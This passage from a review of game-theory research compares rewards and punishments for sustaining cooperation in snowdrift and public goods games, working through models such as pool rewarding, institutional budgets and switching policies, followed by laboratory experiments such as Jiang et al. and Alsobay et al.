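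Raising the payment does not always reduce defection. With s = 0.1, the population ends with 77.5% rewarders, 22.5% defectors and no second-order free riders (cooperators who pay nothing into the fund). Once s passes about 0.21, these free riders can survive, and raising s further only increases their share. At s = 0.5, they make up half the population and rewarders 36%, while defectors stay at 14.3% and earnings at 1.11.

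If m is above 2, the second-order problem disappears, because a rewarder gets back more than it contributes to the fund even after giving half to its partner. Defectors also disappear if s(m − 1) is larger than r. If m is below 2, some defectors must remain, because without them rewarders would earn less than cooperators.

### Larger groups

The same reasoning works for groups of N. A rewarder's payment comes back to it in full if nobody else in the group contributes, by half if one other person does, and so on. Averaging over all groups gives

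f_R − f_C = s[m(1 − y^N)/(N(1 − y)) − 1].

With the benefit and cost used earlier for groups (b = 1.3 and c = 0.6), rare rewarders can invade the stable mixture if m is above 1.54 in pairs, 1.75 in groups of five and 1.80 in groups of ten. The threshold never exceeds about 1.85 because larger groups have a smaller share of cooperators, so a rewarder seldom has to divide the proceeds among many people. But if everyone contributed, rewarders would do as well as cooperators only if m were at least N.

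Mao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pool-rewarding in N-person snowdrift game*, studied this kind of fund in well-mixed and spatial populations. They also found that defectors indirectly protect rewarders. In well-mixed populations, a higher multiplier for the fund tended to make the strategies' shares of the population oscillate, while a higher return on the work tended to make them settle.

In spatial populations, rewarders could take over entirely even with a low multiplier, provided each paid only a small amount. Larger payments greatly increased second-order free riding. The same pattern appears in the two drivers' calculation, which has no spatial structure.

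Sasaki and Unemi (2011), in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, modelled a voluntary reward fund in a public goods game and found that rewarders, cooperators and defectors displace one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. For example, in a group of five, each contribution of 1 might be tripled and shared among all five members, while each rewarder also puts 1 into a fund that doubles it.

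A lone rewarder among defectors loses 0.4 by contributing to the public good but gains 1 from the fund, because nobody else qualifies for a share. Once everyone is a rewarder, each gets back only 0.4 of its own payment, so a player who stops paying into the fund gains 0.6. Cooperators replace the rewarders, and defectors, who save another 0.4, replace the cooperators. Rewarders can then spread again. In an infinitely large population where everyone has to play and nobody has a reputation, cooperation survives but keeps rising and falling.

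Diminishing returns can end these cycles. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, varied the value of additional contributions in a model with this kind of fund. The three types moved towards a stable mixture when each contribution added less than the one before, but their shares swung more and more widely when each added more. In the snowdrift game the first worker provides the whole benefit, so returns diminish as sharply as possible, which helps to explain why the two drivers settle down. Mao and colleagues found oscillations, which suggests that larger groups do not always settle down.

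### Escaping from universal defection

When a task needs several contributors, a population can get stuck with everyone defecting, and a fund can then be useful even if it does not last. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, studied groups in which each member gets 1 if enough members contribute and 1 − p otherwise, so p is each member's loss when the group fails.

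In their main example, three of five members must contribute. A contribution costs 0.1, and each rewarder pays another 0.1 into a fund that multiplies it by 2.5. A lone rewarder among defectors gains a net 0.15 from the fund, which more than covers the cost of contributing. Rewarders therefore spread even though the task still fails. As contributors become common, cooperators who pay nothing into the fund displace the rewarders.

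In the linear public goods game, defectors would return once second-order free riders had ended the reward fund. In the snowdrift game, if failure lowers payoffs enough, cooperators are by then numerous enough to sustain cooperation without the fund, so the free riders do no harm. The payoffs imply that rewarders gain on cooperators only while more than 52% of the population defects. If a failed task yields nothing, the population ends with about 85% cooperators and no rewarders. If all five group members have to contribute, it ends with full cooperation.

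If p is too small, the population has no cooperative state to reach and keeps cycling. In the basic snowdrift game, the population does not get stuck in universal defection, so a fund can raise cooperation only while people keep paying into it.

*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2015) examines a fixed reward that all the volunteers in a group share. The money comes from outside or from a compulsory fee, so rewarders don't have to evolve to provide it. A population without volunteers becomes unstable once the total reward exceeds the cost of volunteering, because a lone volunteer collects the whole reward.

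That may still leave too few volunteers to do the job. In one of their examples, groups have 20 members, ten of whom must volunteer, and each volunteer gives up 12% of what each member would lose if the group failed. Their equations imply that a reward worth what two volunteers give up would raise the share of volunteers from zero to only about 8%, or fewer than two per group. With a reward worth slightly more than what four volunteers give up, the share would rise to about 62%.

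Between these amounts, a group size that would leave a new population with few volunteers can sustain many in a population that already has them. Chen and colleagues found that temporarily increasing the group size could move a population from the state with few volunteers to the one with many. Their reward pool also grows with group size, because they set it as a proportion of what it would cost for everyone to volunteer.

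Institutions can also adjust the reward. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023), the reward falls as the number of cooperators in a group rises. In a standard public goods game, defectors take over unless the reward covers the net cost of contributing, so very small institutional rewards have no effect. In the two drivers' game, even a small outside payment of v to every driver who shovels lowers the share of defectors from r to r − v.

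### When people choose how much to give

So far, players have either given rewards or not given them. In his 2016 paper on the continuous snowdrift game, Sasaki let players choose how much to work and how much to donate to a reward fund, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two players meet, benefit equally from their combined work, and split the fund in proportion to how much work each did. The fund pays out 1.75 for every 1 donated.

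A donation is worthwhile only if the donor gets back at least 57% of what the donation adds to the fund. When everyone works equally hard, each player gets 50%. In a population that began with everyone working and donating as much as possible, donations therefore fell to zero and the level of work fell to 0.5.

The paper gives the condition for this decline as r − s < 0, where r is the fund's multiplier and s is the cost of donating one unit. That condition fails with the paper's own values, r = 1.75 and s = 1. It should read r/2 − s < 0, because a donor in a uniform population gets back only half of the multiplied donation.

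The population then split into people who worked more and people who worked less. The harder workers received more than half of the fund whenever they met someone who worked less, and they began to donate again. In the end, one group worked and donated the maximum, while the other worked at a level of 0.29 and donated nothing. When members of the two groups met, the harder worker took 78% of the fund.

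The payoff functions imply that about 58% of the population belonged to the hard-working group, and that average earnings rose from 2.6 before the split to about 3.4. Without the fund, the same population would split into people who do everything and people who do nothing, and average earnings would fall to 2.3. Even so, the split allows rewards to start spreading because, as in the two drivers' calculation, donors need partners who qualify for less of the fund than they do.

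Rewards can also cause such a split. *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2023) models groups that play several rounds and need a minimum number of cooperators in each. Each player has a fixed probability of cooperating. If only players who cooperate in every round receive the reward, the population can divide into players who always cooperate and players who never do.

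If a reward goes only to people who cooperate in all five rounds, someone who cooperates half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of getting it. If instead half the population always cooperates and half never does, the total amount of cooperation is the same, but half the people get the reward. Fines for defecting in every round have the opposite effect. Someone who cooperates half the time escapes the fine 31 times out of 32, so they have little reason to move to either extreme.

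Sasaki had left open how such a split would affect punishment. Glaubitz and Fu's result suggests that fines are less likely to produce a split, but it does not show whether punishers could spread after one, because no player in their main model pays for the fines or the rewards. The split is also fragile, since one of the two groups repeatedly collapsed and formed again when players could make their second move depend on their first.

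### From rewards to punishment

A reward fund may also help punishers. Sasaki and colleagues tested this in groups of five playing the linear public goods game, where contributions triple. Cooperators, defectors and rewarders were common at the start, and only one person in 10,000 was a pool punisher, but the punishers eventually took over. Without rewarders, rare punishers never spread, whether or not people could stay out of the game.

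The punishers needed a bonus, which in the example was a share of the reward fund twice as large as other contributors received. Rewarders paid 1 into the fund, which doubled it, and punishing cost only 0.1. In a group with one rewarder, one cooperator and two defectors, the fifth member would get 0.67 from the fund as a cooperator and 1 as a punisher. After paying for punishment, a punisher was therefore 0.23 ahead of a cooperator.

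Once punishers were common, they no longer needed the bonus. Their fund imposed the same fine on defectors and on cooperators who had not paid into it. In a group with four punishers, that fine was 0.64. This was more than the 0.50 a defector saved by contributing to neither the public good nor the fund, and more than the 0.10 a cooperator saved by not paying into the fund, so neither could spread. Rewarders escaped the fine but paid ten times as much into their own fund as punishers paid into theirs, and they too disappeared. Sasaki and colleagues compare the bonus to a subsidy that expires after it has changed people's behaviour.

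Even when rewarders were initially as rare as punishers, punishment could still emerge if people were free to stay out. The population first cycled between cooperators, defectors and people who stayed out. Then rewarders spread, which allowed punishers to get started and replace them. But unless punishers also fined second-order free riders, their rise was temporary and the population went back to cycling.

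Sasaki and colleagues did not model the snowdrift game, though their main result also held with diminishing returns. The two drivers' mixture with a reward fund gives an idea of how large a bonus punishers would need in the snowdrift game. Suppose a few peer punishers appear who contribute nothing to the fund, again with α = 0.1. With 14.3% defectors, a punisher earns 0.014 less than a cooperator if both receive the same share of rewards. The punisher would earn as much as a cooperator if it got 54.5% of the proceeds, instead of half, whenever it met a rewarder. With two thirds, equivalent to the double share in the public goods model, punishers would increase at a rate of 0.038.

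### Where the extra money comes from

All these voluntary funds pay out more than people put in, and they fail without that surplus. If m = 1, a rewarder in the two drivers' game earns s(1 − y)/2 less than a cooperator, so rewarders cannot spread in any mixture that includes people who shovel. At r = 0.3, each unit paid in must attract or produce at least 0.54 more.

Sasaki and Uchida call the multiplier an interest rate, a term that doesn't specify where the extra value comes from. Sasaki and colleagues have in mind a matching fund, in which an outside donor adds to what people give. The extra value could also come from what the fund buys. For example, drivers might pay towards a snow blower that only those who help clear the road may borrow, and it might be worth more to them than it cost.

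In the two drivers' example, the reward fund raises total earnings even if it only passes on an outside donor's money. Average earnings rise by 0.20, from 0.91 to 1.11. Of that increase, 0.135 is the surplus paid out by the fund, and the other 0.07 or so comes from clearing the snow more often. If the donor's spending counts as a loss, the average is 0.98, still above 0.91.

The drivers could provide the surplus themselves through a compulsory levy of 0.135 per meeting. Everyone would pay the same, so the levy would not change which strategies spread, and each driver would keep 0.98. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their compulsory fee. But somebody has to enforce the levy, and a model of voluntary rewards does not explain how that enforcer arose.

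The result also depends on the fund multiplying a single person's payment. *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015) applies the multiplier only when at least two people have paid, so that a lone player cannot reward itself. Under that rule, a rare rewarder in the two drivers' game would get its payment back when it met a defector and lose half of it when it met a cooperator. With s = 0.25, rewarders would decline at a rate of 0.0875, whatever the multiplier. The rule makes sense if the surplus comes from people working together, but a matching donor could match one person's payment.

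Defectors might also set up their own fund. In the stable mixture at r = 0.3, a defectors' fund with the same payment and multiplier would grow faster than the shovellers' fund (0.12 compared with 0.034), because its members would meet more people who do not qualify for a share. With both funds, everyone would end up paying into one or the other and receiving the same surplus, and the population would return to 70% who shovel and 30% who don't.

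Szolnoki and Perc studied this problem in a public goods game where only those who pay into a fund can draw on it. In a well-mixed population that started with equal numbers of rewarding cooperators and rewarding defectors, the defectors won unless the public good returned more to each contributor than they contributed. On a square lattice, rewards could help cooperators even though defectors had an equally good fund. When contributions to the public good were multiplied by 3.5, raising the multiplier of both funds could shift the population from rewarding defectors to rewarding cooperators. Both types needed to cluster to benefit from their funds, but only clusters of cooperators also produced the public good.

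An outside donor could help punishers too. If the donor gave them 0.15 for each fine that cost them 0.10 to impose, they would earn more than cooperators whenever there were defectors, and rare punishers would grow at a rate of 0.015 in the stable mixture. Part of the apparent advantage of rewards therefore comes from comparing subsidized rewarders with unsubsidized punishers.

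## Once in place, does punishment or reward sustain more cooperation, and at what cost?

An incentive that spreads easily when few people use it may still be costly to maintain. If nearly everyone already shovels and the incentive only has to keep them shoveling, rewards lose much of the advantage they have at the start.

The average cost per meeting is αy for a peer punisher and α(1 − y) for a peer rewarder, where y is the fraction of defectors and α is the cost of punishing or rewarding once. With 5% defectors and α = 0.1, the punisher's cost is 0.005 and the rewarder's is 0.095, so a rewarder who stops rewarding gains 19 times as much as a punisher who stops punishing. The two costs are equal when half the population defects.

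A reward lowers the rewarder's earnings but not the population's total if the partner gains as much as the rewarder gives up, whereas a fine leaves both drivers poorer. Fines therefore reduce average earnings when people make mistakes. Suppose everyone fines whoever fails to shovel, with r = 0.3, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and each driver accidentally fails 5% of the time. Fines and the cost of imposing them then take 0.03 per person per meeting, and average earnings are about 0.97. If drivers fail more than about 12% of the time, everyone earns less than the 0.91 they would get in the stable mixture without punishment.

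### Fining or rewarding the whole group

Sometimes nobody can tell who did the work. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, therefore studied incentives that fall on every member of a group alike. They used the N-person snowdrift game, with a benefit b and a shared cost c as before. If a group contains d defectors, each member, including those who worked, loses

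p(1 − 1/(d + 1)),

where p sets the severity of the fine. One defector costs everyone p/2, and further defectors add less and less.

A player who stops working in a fully cooperative group of N saves c/N and loses p/2, where p is the fine, so full cooperation is stable if p is above 2c/N. For a collective reward of size w, Gao and colleagues give the condition as w above (N − 1)c. With ten people and c = 0.5b, the fine has to exceed 0.1b, while the reward has to exceed 4.5b, where b is what the finished job is worth to each member.

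Much of this gap comes from the formulas chosen for the fine and the reward. The reward follows *Enhanced cooperation and harmonious population in an evolutionary N-person snowdrift game* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2010), where it represents the benefit of finishing sooner when more people share the work. A reward of w(1 − 1/n) for n workers gives the condition above. The tenth worker then adds only w/90 to each member's reward, whereas the first defector triggers half the maximum fine. If the fine grew by p/N with each defector and the reward by w/N with each worker, p and w would each have to exceed c, and neither incentive would be stronger.

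Stable full cooperation may also be hard to reach. In large groups, Gao and colleagues found a second stable state in which cooperators and defectors coexist. For groups of ten with c = 0.5b and p = 0.2b, twice the required fine, their equations imply that the population reaches full cooperation only if it starts with more than about 90% cooperators. Otherwise it settles at 13% cooperators, almost the same as without fines. Raising p to 0.5b lowers the starting threshold to about 77%.

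The result does not show how punishment starts. The paper's abstract describes some players as punishing the rest, but the payoffs include only cooperators and defectors. The money for punishment comes from outside or from compulsory contributions, so no player can save money by leaving the punishing to others, as cooperators can in the group model by Xu and colleagues.

### An institution with a fixed budget

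In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) studied a linear public goods game with an institution that can identify defectors and fine them. The institution has a budget of I for each of the n members of a group. If it rewards, the contributors split nI. If it punishes, the defectors split a fine of the same total size. In a group of five, a lone defector therefore loses 5I, while five defectors lose I each.

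Fines sustain full cooperation in a group of n members if the total incentive budget, nI, exceeds the contribution c that a lone defector saves. Rewards require a larger budget because it is split among all the members, so each member's share, I, must exceed c. With five members and a contribution of 1, the budget per member must exceed 0.2 for fines and 1 for rewards.

Between those two values, fines lead to either full cooperation or full defection, depending on the starting shares, while rewards lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. In *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, Sasaki (2013) calls this mixture typical of a snowdrift game. The percentages below are for groups of five and follow from the paper's payoff formulas.

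| Budget per member | Fines: cooperators needed at the start | Rewards: cooperators in the stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% |

Sasaki and colleagues found that if people may stay out of the game, fines lead to full cooperation in the long run from any starting point, not just a good one, provided that people occasionally try another strategy. As in the model by Hauert and colleagues, people leave when defectors take over, which gives cooperators a new chance to spread. Any budget for fines above 0.2 then stops defectors from exploiting the cooperators. Rewards still need a budget of 1 for full cooperation, five times as much.

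Fines can sustain full cooperation on a smaller budget than rewards and still leave people with less. Suppose that contributions triple, taking part costs 0.5, and members also pay the institution's budget. With fines and a budget of 0.2, full cooperation gives each member 1.3, because members do not get the 0.2 back even when there is nobody to fine. With rewards and a budget of 1, each member gets the money back and ends up with 1.5. Fines would also give 1.5 if the institution returned what it did not use. But a reward budget of 0.5 supports only 48% cooperators, and the average member earns about 0.44.

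The same kind of institution would also work well in the two drivers' game. Fines produce full cooperation if the budget per driver, I, is above r/2, and rewards do so if I is above r. At r = 0.3, these thresholds are 0.15 and 0.30. Fines work from any starting mixture of cooperators and defectors, even if drivers cannot stay out, because cooperators in this game can already spread among defectors.

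Who gets the unused money matters even more here. If the drivers pay 0.15 each and the institution spends it whether or not anyone defects, they end up with 0.85, less than the 0.91 they would earn with no institution. With a refund they would earn 1. A more effective fine would also help. If each 1 spent took 5 from a defector, as in the peer punishment example, 0.03 each would be enough and the drivers would keep 0.97.

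In larger snowdrift groups, the outcome again depends on the initial level of cooperation. With ten people and c = 0.5b, a budget of 0.01b per member is enough to sustain full cooperation, but it would barely change the level of cooperation in a population that starts with 13% cooperators.

### Rewards first, fines later

A fixed budget provides a larger incentive per person when fewer people qualify, which favours rewards while cooperators are rare and fines once they are common. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) let an institution divide its budget between the two in any proportion and change the division as cooperation spread. They proved that, in a well-mixed population, cooperators gain most if the institution spends everything on rewards until cooperators reach a certain share of the population and everything on fines above that share, and that changing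 the division gradually is never better.

If fines and rewards are equally effective per unit of money, the switch should come at 50% cooperators, which is also where peer punishers and peer rewarders pay equal amounts. If fines are one and a half times as effective, the formula gives a switch at about 38%.

In the main example, contributions in a group of five are doubled and shared equally among all members, so contributing 1 has a net cost of 0.6. Guaranteeing full cooperation from any starting point takes a budget of 0.6 per member with rewards alone or fines alone, but only 0.31 with a switch from one to the other.

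Chen and colleagues also calculated that removing a single defector from an otherwise cooperative population would cost the institution between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much with rewards as with fines. That ratio depends partly on population size, since the institution has to keep rewarding everyone until the one defector disappears. When the population started with a single cooperator, fines alone cost about as much as rewards or slightly more, and the switching policy cost less than either.

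On a square lattice, the institution could respond to each neighbourhood separately. With rewards alone and a budget of 0.22, cooperators spread but defectors remained scattered among them. When the institution had the same budget but switched to fines wherever cooperators became common, the scattered groups of cooperators grew into solid clusters and eventually covered the lattice. Basing the switch on the local share of cooperators worked better than basing it on their share of the whole population.

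Rewarding cooperators before fining defectors is less useful in the snowdrift game. It would speed up the shift to cooperation but would not reduce the budget for fines needed to complete it.

### When individuals choose to reward or punish

*Carrot or Stick?* (Herold, 2012) models people who differ in their willingness to reward or punish, without an institution that can make everyone pay. Evolution favours whichever type earns more. A first player decides whether to pay a cost to help a second, who can then pay to reward the help or to punish its absence. People interact in small groups that form at random and regularly break up. The first player knows how common each type is in the group but not which type the second player is, and helps only if the expected reward or fine makes helping worthwhile.

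In an example from Herold's 2003 discussion paper, each group has 20 first players and 20 second players. Helping costs 1 and gives the other player 5, and a reward worth 2 costs 1 to give. First players help only if at least 11 of the 20 second players are rewarders.

When rewarders are rare, they seldom give up any payoff to reward others, because hardly anyone helps. The few groups with enough rewarders earn far more than the rest, and most of the second players in them are rewarders, so rewarders spread. Once they are common, they constantly give up payoff to reward help, while selfish second players in the same groups get help without rewarding it. The population settles at about 59% rewarders.

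Punishers have the opposite problem. When they are rare, they keep paying for fines that are too infrequent to change anyone's behaviour, but once they are common, first players help and there is nobody to fine. Herold attributes the difference to rewarders paying only when they induce cooperation and punishers paying only when they fail to. With the same numbers as before and a fine of 2 that costs the punisher 1, punishers take over if they start above roughly 44% and otherwise vanish.

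Rewarders can bring the population past that point. A rewarder persuades first players to help as effectively as a punisher does, so fines are needed as rarely with 59% rewarders as with 59% punishers. A few punishers can then invade and displace both the rewarders and the selfish players. If rewarders settled below 44%, rare punishers would fail to spread. A voluntary reward fund similarly helped pool punishers get started, but here the punishers need no bonus.

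In this model, punishment can sustain full cooperation even when helping is wasteful. If helping cost the helper 1 and gave the other player only 0.8, each act would lower total earnings by 0.2, but enough punishers could still force people to help. Rewarders survive only if both players end up better off than they would without help.

The groups are essential. In one large population, rewarding dies out. Punishers can persist for a while if they are already common, but nothing restores their numbers after a small decline, and occasional mistakes by first players are enough to eliminate them. Punishers have the same weaknesses in the well-mixed snowdrift game.

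### Why the models differ

In all the models, fines can protect full cooperation at least as cheaply as rewards, and in all but one, rewards are better at getting cooperation started. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed fine for every defector would have the same effect on behaviour as a fixed reward of the same size for every cooperator, because both change the difference in earnings by the same amount. The two would differ only in how often somebody has to pay. In the two drivers' game, either would have to exceed r.

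Differences in strength therefore depend on how an incentive changes with the number of people who qualify for it. Sasaki and colleagues found that their results held under several rules, as long as each defector's expected fine fell as the number of defectors rose. One such rule punishes only one defector. The collective incentives in Gao and colleagues' model depend more heavily on particular formulas.

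Gao and colleagues found an exception when they extended that model to a host species and its partners, such as fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them. A fig tree cannot always tell which wasps have cooperated, but it can punish them all by aborting figs. In this version, a large enough fine could end universal defection, while rewards of any size left it stable. The fine on each partner falls by half as soon as one of them cooperates, so even a lone cooperator has something to gain. In the models of Chen, Sasaki and their colleagues, a lone cooperator among many defectors avoids only a small part of the total fine but can collect the entire reward.

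The other major difference is whether people can refuse to contribute to punishment or rewards. The institutional models make contributions mandatory, so they have no second-order free riders. Herold's model lets people refuse, but a punisher may gain more from tipping its group into cooperation than it loses by imposing fines. Punishers in the well-mixed snowdrift game have neither mandatory contributions nor this group benefit to help them.

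## What do experiments with people show?

In most of the models described so far, players keep the same strategy until they copy someone who earns more. People in a laboratory can punish in one round and stop in the next, and they may cooperate because they expect a fine. Most experiments on punishment and reward use public goods games, but one used the snowdrift game.

### Mild and severe fines in the snowdrift game

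For *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly* (2013), Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki recruited 320 students at Wenzhou University in China, who played in groups of five for 25 periods. In each period, a player either cooperated or defected against all four other members at once. The payoffs were the two drivers' rescaled payoffs, so each player earned 4 per period if everyone cooperated.

Without punishment, cooperation fell as r rose, as the theory predicts. At r = 0.8 the most common group had one cooperator, which matches the stable mixture of 20%. At r = 0.2 the most common group had three cooperators, one fewer than the stable mixture implies.

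In other sessions, cooperators could pay a fixed fee of 1 after each period to punish all the defectors in their group. If at least one cooperator paid, each defector lost 2 in the mild version or 4 in the severe one.

At r = 0.2, punishment raised cooperation, but the severe fine raised it no more than the mild one. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cooperators was 71% to 85% with the mild fine and 65% to 89% with the severe one. Average payoffs were 3.41 to 3.56 with the mild fine and 3.09 to 3.40 with the severe one. Players earned less with either fine than without punishment.

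The payoffs explain why. A group of five with three cooperators and no punishment earns 3.6 per member. With four cooperators it earns 4 per member, the same as with five, because no two defectors meet. If one member then pays to fine the last defector, the average drops to 3.4 with the mild fine and 3.0 with the severe one. Either drop is larger than the 0.4 per member the group gained when the first defector switched to cooperating.

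At r = 0.8, players cooperated much more with the severe fine than with the mild one. Groups most often had two cooperators with the mild fine and three with the severe one. The share of players who cooperated twice in a row rose from 27.0% with the mild fine to 49.7% with the severe one, and the share who defected twice in a row fell from 50.4% to 22.4%. These appear to be shares of all players. Jiang and colleagues report that the severe fine also raised average payoffs. The mild fine lowered them, from a range of 1.72–2.15 without punishment to 1.31–1.71.

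The payoffs predict this pattern, although small fines may also work partly for psychological reasons, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Defecting earns the most when the other four members all cooperate, and it then earns 4r more than cooperating. At r = 0.2 this gain is 0.8, so a fine of 2 is enough and doubling it adds nothing. At r = 0.8 the gain is 3.2, which only the severe fine of 4 exceeds.

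The experiment tests how defectors react to fines, not whether punishers can spread. Its rules made punishing unusually cheap, since one payment fined everyone. Even so, if fined defectors kept defecting, a lone punisher in the stable mixture would lose about 15% of its earnings at r = 0.2 and 69% at r = 0.8.

But some defectors did switch to cooperating, and each one who switches gives every cooperator in the group an extra r per period. If the switch lasts and the group stays together, a punisher who converts one defector recovers the payment within two periods at r = 0.8 and after five at r = 0.2. Punishers could therefore have made a net gain, as they do in Roberts' model of responsive defectors, though cooperators who never paid to punish would have gained more.

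### Leaving punishment to the strongest

Punishment is a volunteer's dilemma when one punisher is enough and that punisher still gains overall. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) tested this in the laboratory in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, with 120 students from two universities in Zurich (Przepiorka, *Replication data*, 2013). Cooperation persisted even though only some people punished. When punishing cost one member less than the rest, groups mostly left it to that member without discussing it, and punishment became more effective and less wasteful.

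A follow-up with 216 students separates the reasons people punish. In Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, one member of each group of four could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any victim could then pay to restore everyone's money. In the second half, a punished thief also lost 60 units. New groups formed after each of the 30 rounds, so punishers could not count on meeting the same thief again.

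The last column of the table is calculated from the punishment rates. A thief gained 150 if nobody punished them and lost 60 if somebody did.

| What a punisher gained or lost | Thieves punished | Punished by exactly one person | Chances to steal that people took, with the penalty | Average gain from stealing, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would lose 5 | 44% | 35% | 63% | 58 |
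| One would lose 5, two would lose 15 | 60% | 53% | 41% | 24 |
| Everyone would gain 25 | 73% | 50% | 39% | −3 |
| One would gain 25, two would gain 15 | 81% | 66% | 21% | −20 |

Purely selfish people would never punish in the first two rows, yet victims punished 44% of thieves even when punishing left the punisher worse off. If the three victims decided independently, each punished about 18% of the time. A punisher gave up only 5 units, or 0.05 Swiss francs, and returned 50 units to each of the other two victims.

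Thieves were punished more often when punishing cost some victims more than others, because everyone could tell from the difference who was expected to act. Punishment became more frequent between the first row and the second even though punishing became 10 units more expensive for two of the three victims and no cheaper for the third. The same thing happened between the third row and the fourth.

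Also, in the first two rows, many people who could have stolen did not, even though stealing was still profitable on average.

Przepiorka and Diekmann studied the question again in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (2018). In groups of equals, people became less willing to punish as the group grew, as the theory of the volunteer's dilemma predicts. Unequal groups again relied on the strong member to punish.

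Inequality seems to help only when one person's action is enough. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* reports a public goods experiment in which some players could punish more effectively than others. These groups cooperated and earned about as much as groups of equals with the same average effectiveness. The stronger players punished more than the weaker ones and still earned more.

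### The same question in 360 versions

Experiments like these vary one or two features at a time, which makes it hard to tell how far their results apply in other settings. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once. They collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people in 360 versions of the public goods game. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish one another. Groups of 2 to 20 people played for up to 30 rounds.

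These are not snowdrift games, because a player who contributed one coin got back at most 0.7 coins and so lost money even when no one else contributed.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give. To compare earnings across games, Alsobay and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything, with no punishments or rewards. On that scale, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave of experiments, with 20 new pairs that each ran 8 to 12 times, the fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could be due to chance.

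The averages combine settings with very different results. In the first wave, punishment raised earnings by as much as 43%, from 0.56 to 0.80, and lowered them by as much as 44%, from 0.78 to 0.44. Most versions in that wave ran only once, so Alsobay and colleagues had to average over clusters of similar games. In the second wave, the largest loss was again 44%, but the largest gain was 29%, from 0.63 to 0.81.

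Even the second range probably overstates how much the settings differ, because the best and worst of twenty noisy results are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that a little over a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences. That is still enough to make any general claim that punishment helps or harms groups unreliable.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict earnings with punishment in the second. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

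| Feature | Increase in prediction error | How it affected earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raised them |
| Money starts in the common fund, and players withdraw it | 18% | Raised them if players could give any amount, lowered them if they had to give all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds helped only if players could chat |
| Players can also reward | 4.6% | Raised them |
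| Size of the fine per coin spent | About zero | No clear effect |

Whether contributions were all-or-nothing and whether players could see one another's earnings also ranked high, but their effects depended on other features. Fifty-three experts and 500 laypeople attempted the same predictions, and none did better than the model. As a group, the experts did barely better than someone who always guessed the average. Knowing the theory seems to help little in predicting how several features will combine.

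The last row of the table fits the models least well, because in them a larger fine makes it easier to keep defectors out. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the fine, or that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the first wave. Players may also have made up for a weak fine by using it more, since they could choose how many coins to spend. In the snowdrift experiment, players could impose only the full fine or none, and the size of the fine clearly mattered when r was high.

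Chat probably matters because groups can use it to agree on what deserves a fine and who should impose it. In the models where players meet at random, a rare punisher has no way to make such agreements.

### Rewards, fines or both

Alsobay and colleagues studied how punishment works with and without rewards, but they did not design their experiments to test one against the other. Their 2025 abstract lists rewards among the features that best predicted the outcome. The version published in *Science* in 2026, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, no longer does, judging by the abstract that Rand (2026) posted. Communication comes first in both lists, so the finding on rewards is less secure than the one on communication.

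David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues compared reward and punishment directly by having 192 people play a public goods game in groups of four for 50 rounds (Medical Xpress, 2009). After each round, players could pay to reward or punish each of the other three. When both options were available, rewarding led to higher contributions and earnings, while punishing had no effect on contributions and lowered earnings.

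This seems to contradict the calculation that peer rewarders die out when everyone meets at random, but that calculation uses a model of one-shot rewards. The model leaves out what can happen over 50 rounds with the same partners, when someone who gives a reward can get one in return or persuade the partner to keep contributing.

People can also profit from rewards without helping the group. In some of Alsobay and colleagues' games, a coin spent on a reward gave the recipient 1.5 coins, so two players who gave each other one-coin rewards would each gain half a coin, whether or not they contributed. Higher earnings in an experiment with rewards therefore don't always mean more cooperation. Participants in one game set up a system of mutual rewards, and Alsobay and colleagues left that game out of the analysis.

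The effects of rewards may last longer than those of sanctions. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* compared monetary and non-monetary versions of both. Monetary sanctions produced the highest contributions while they were in force, and non-monetary sanctions the lowest. After the incentives ended, contributions stayed above their original level for a while in all four cases, but the effect of rewards lasted much longer. In the two drivers' model, however, the population returns to its old mixture as soon as the incentive ends.

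Expressing disapproval costs less than imposing a fine, but it is less effective at sustaining cooperation. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* describes an experiment with groups of four people. Each person received 20 lab dollars per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In one condition, each dollar spent on punishment took 10% of the target's earnings. A free rider among three full contributors would earn 44 dollars, compared with 32 for contributing. If each of the other three spent one dollar on punishment, the free rider would be left with 30.80, less than they would have earned by contributing. Disapproval doesn't reduce earnings, so free riding would still pay 12 dollars more.

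Nynke van Miltenburg and colleagues (2014) compared letting individuals punish or reward alone with requiring a majority or unanimous vote. Contributions were highest when individuals could act alone and lowest when everyone had to agree, for both punishment and reward. A vote prevents individuals from punishing generous members, but groups often failed to reach the agreement they needed, and then nobody was punished or rewarded.

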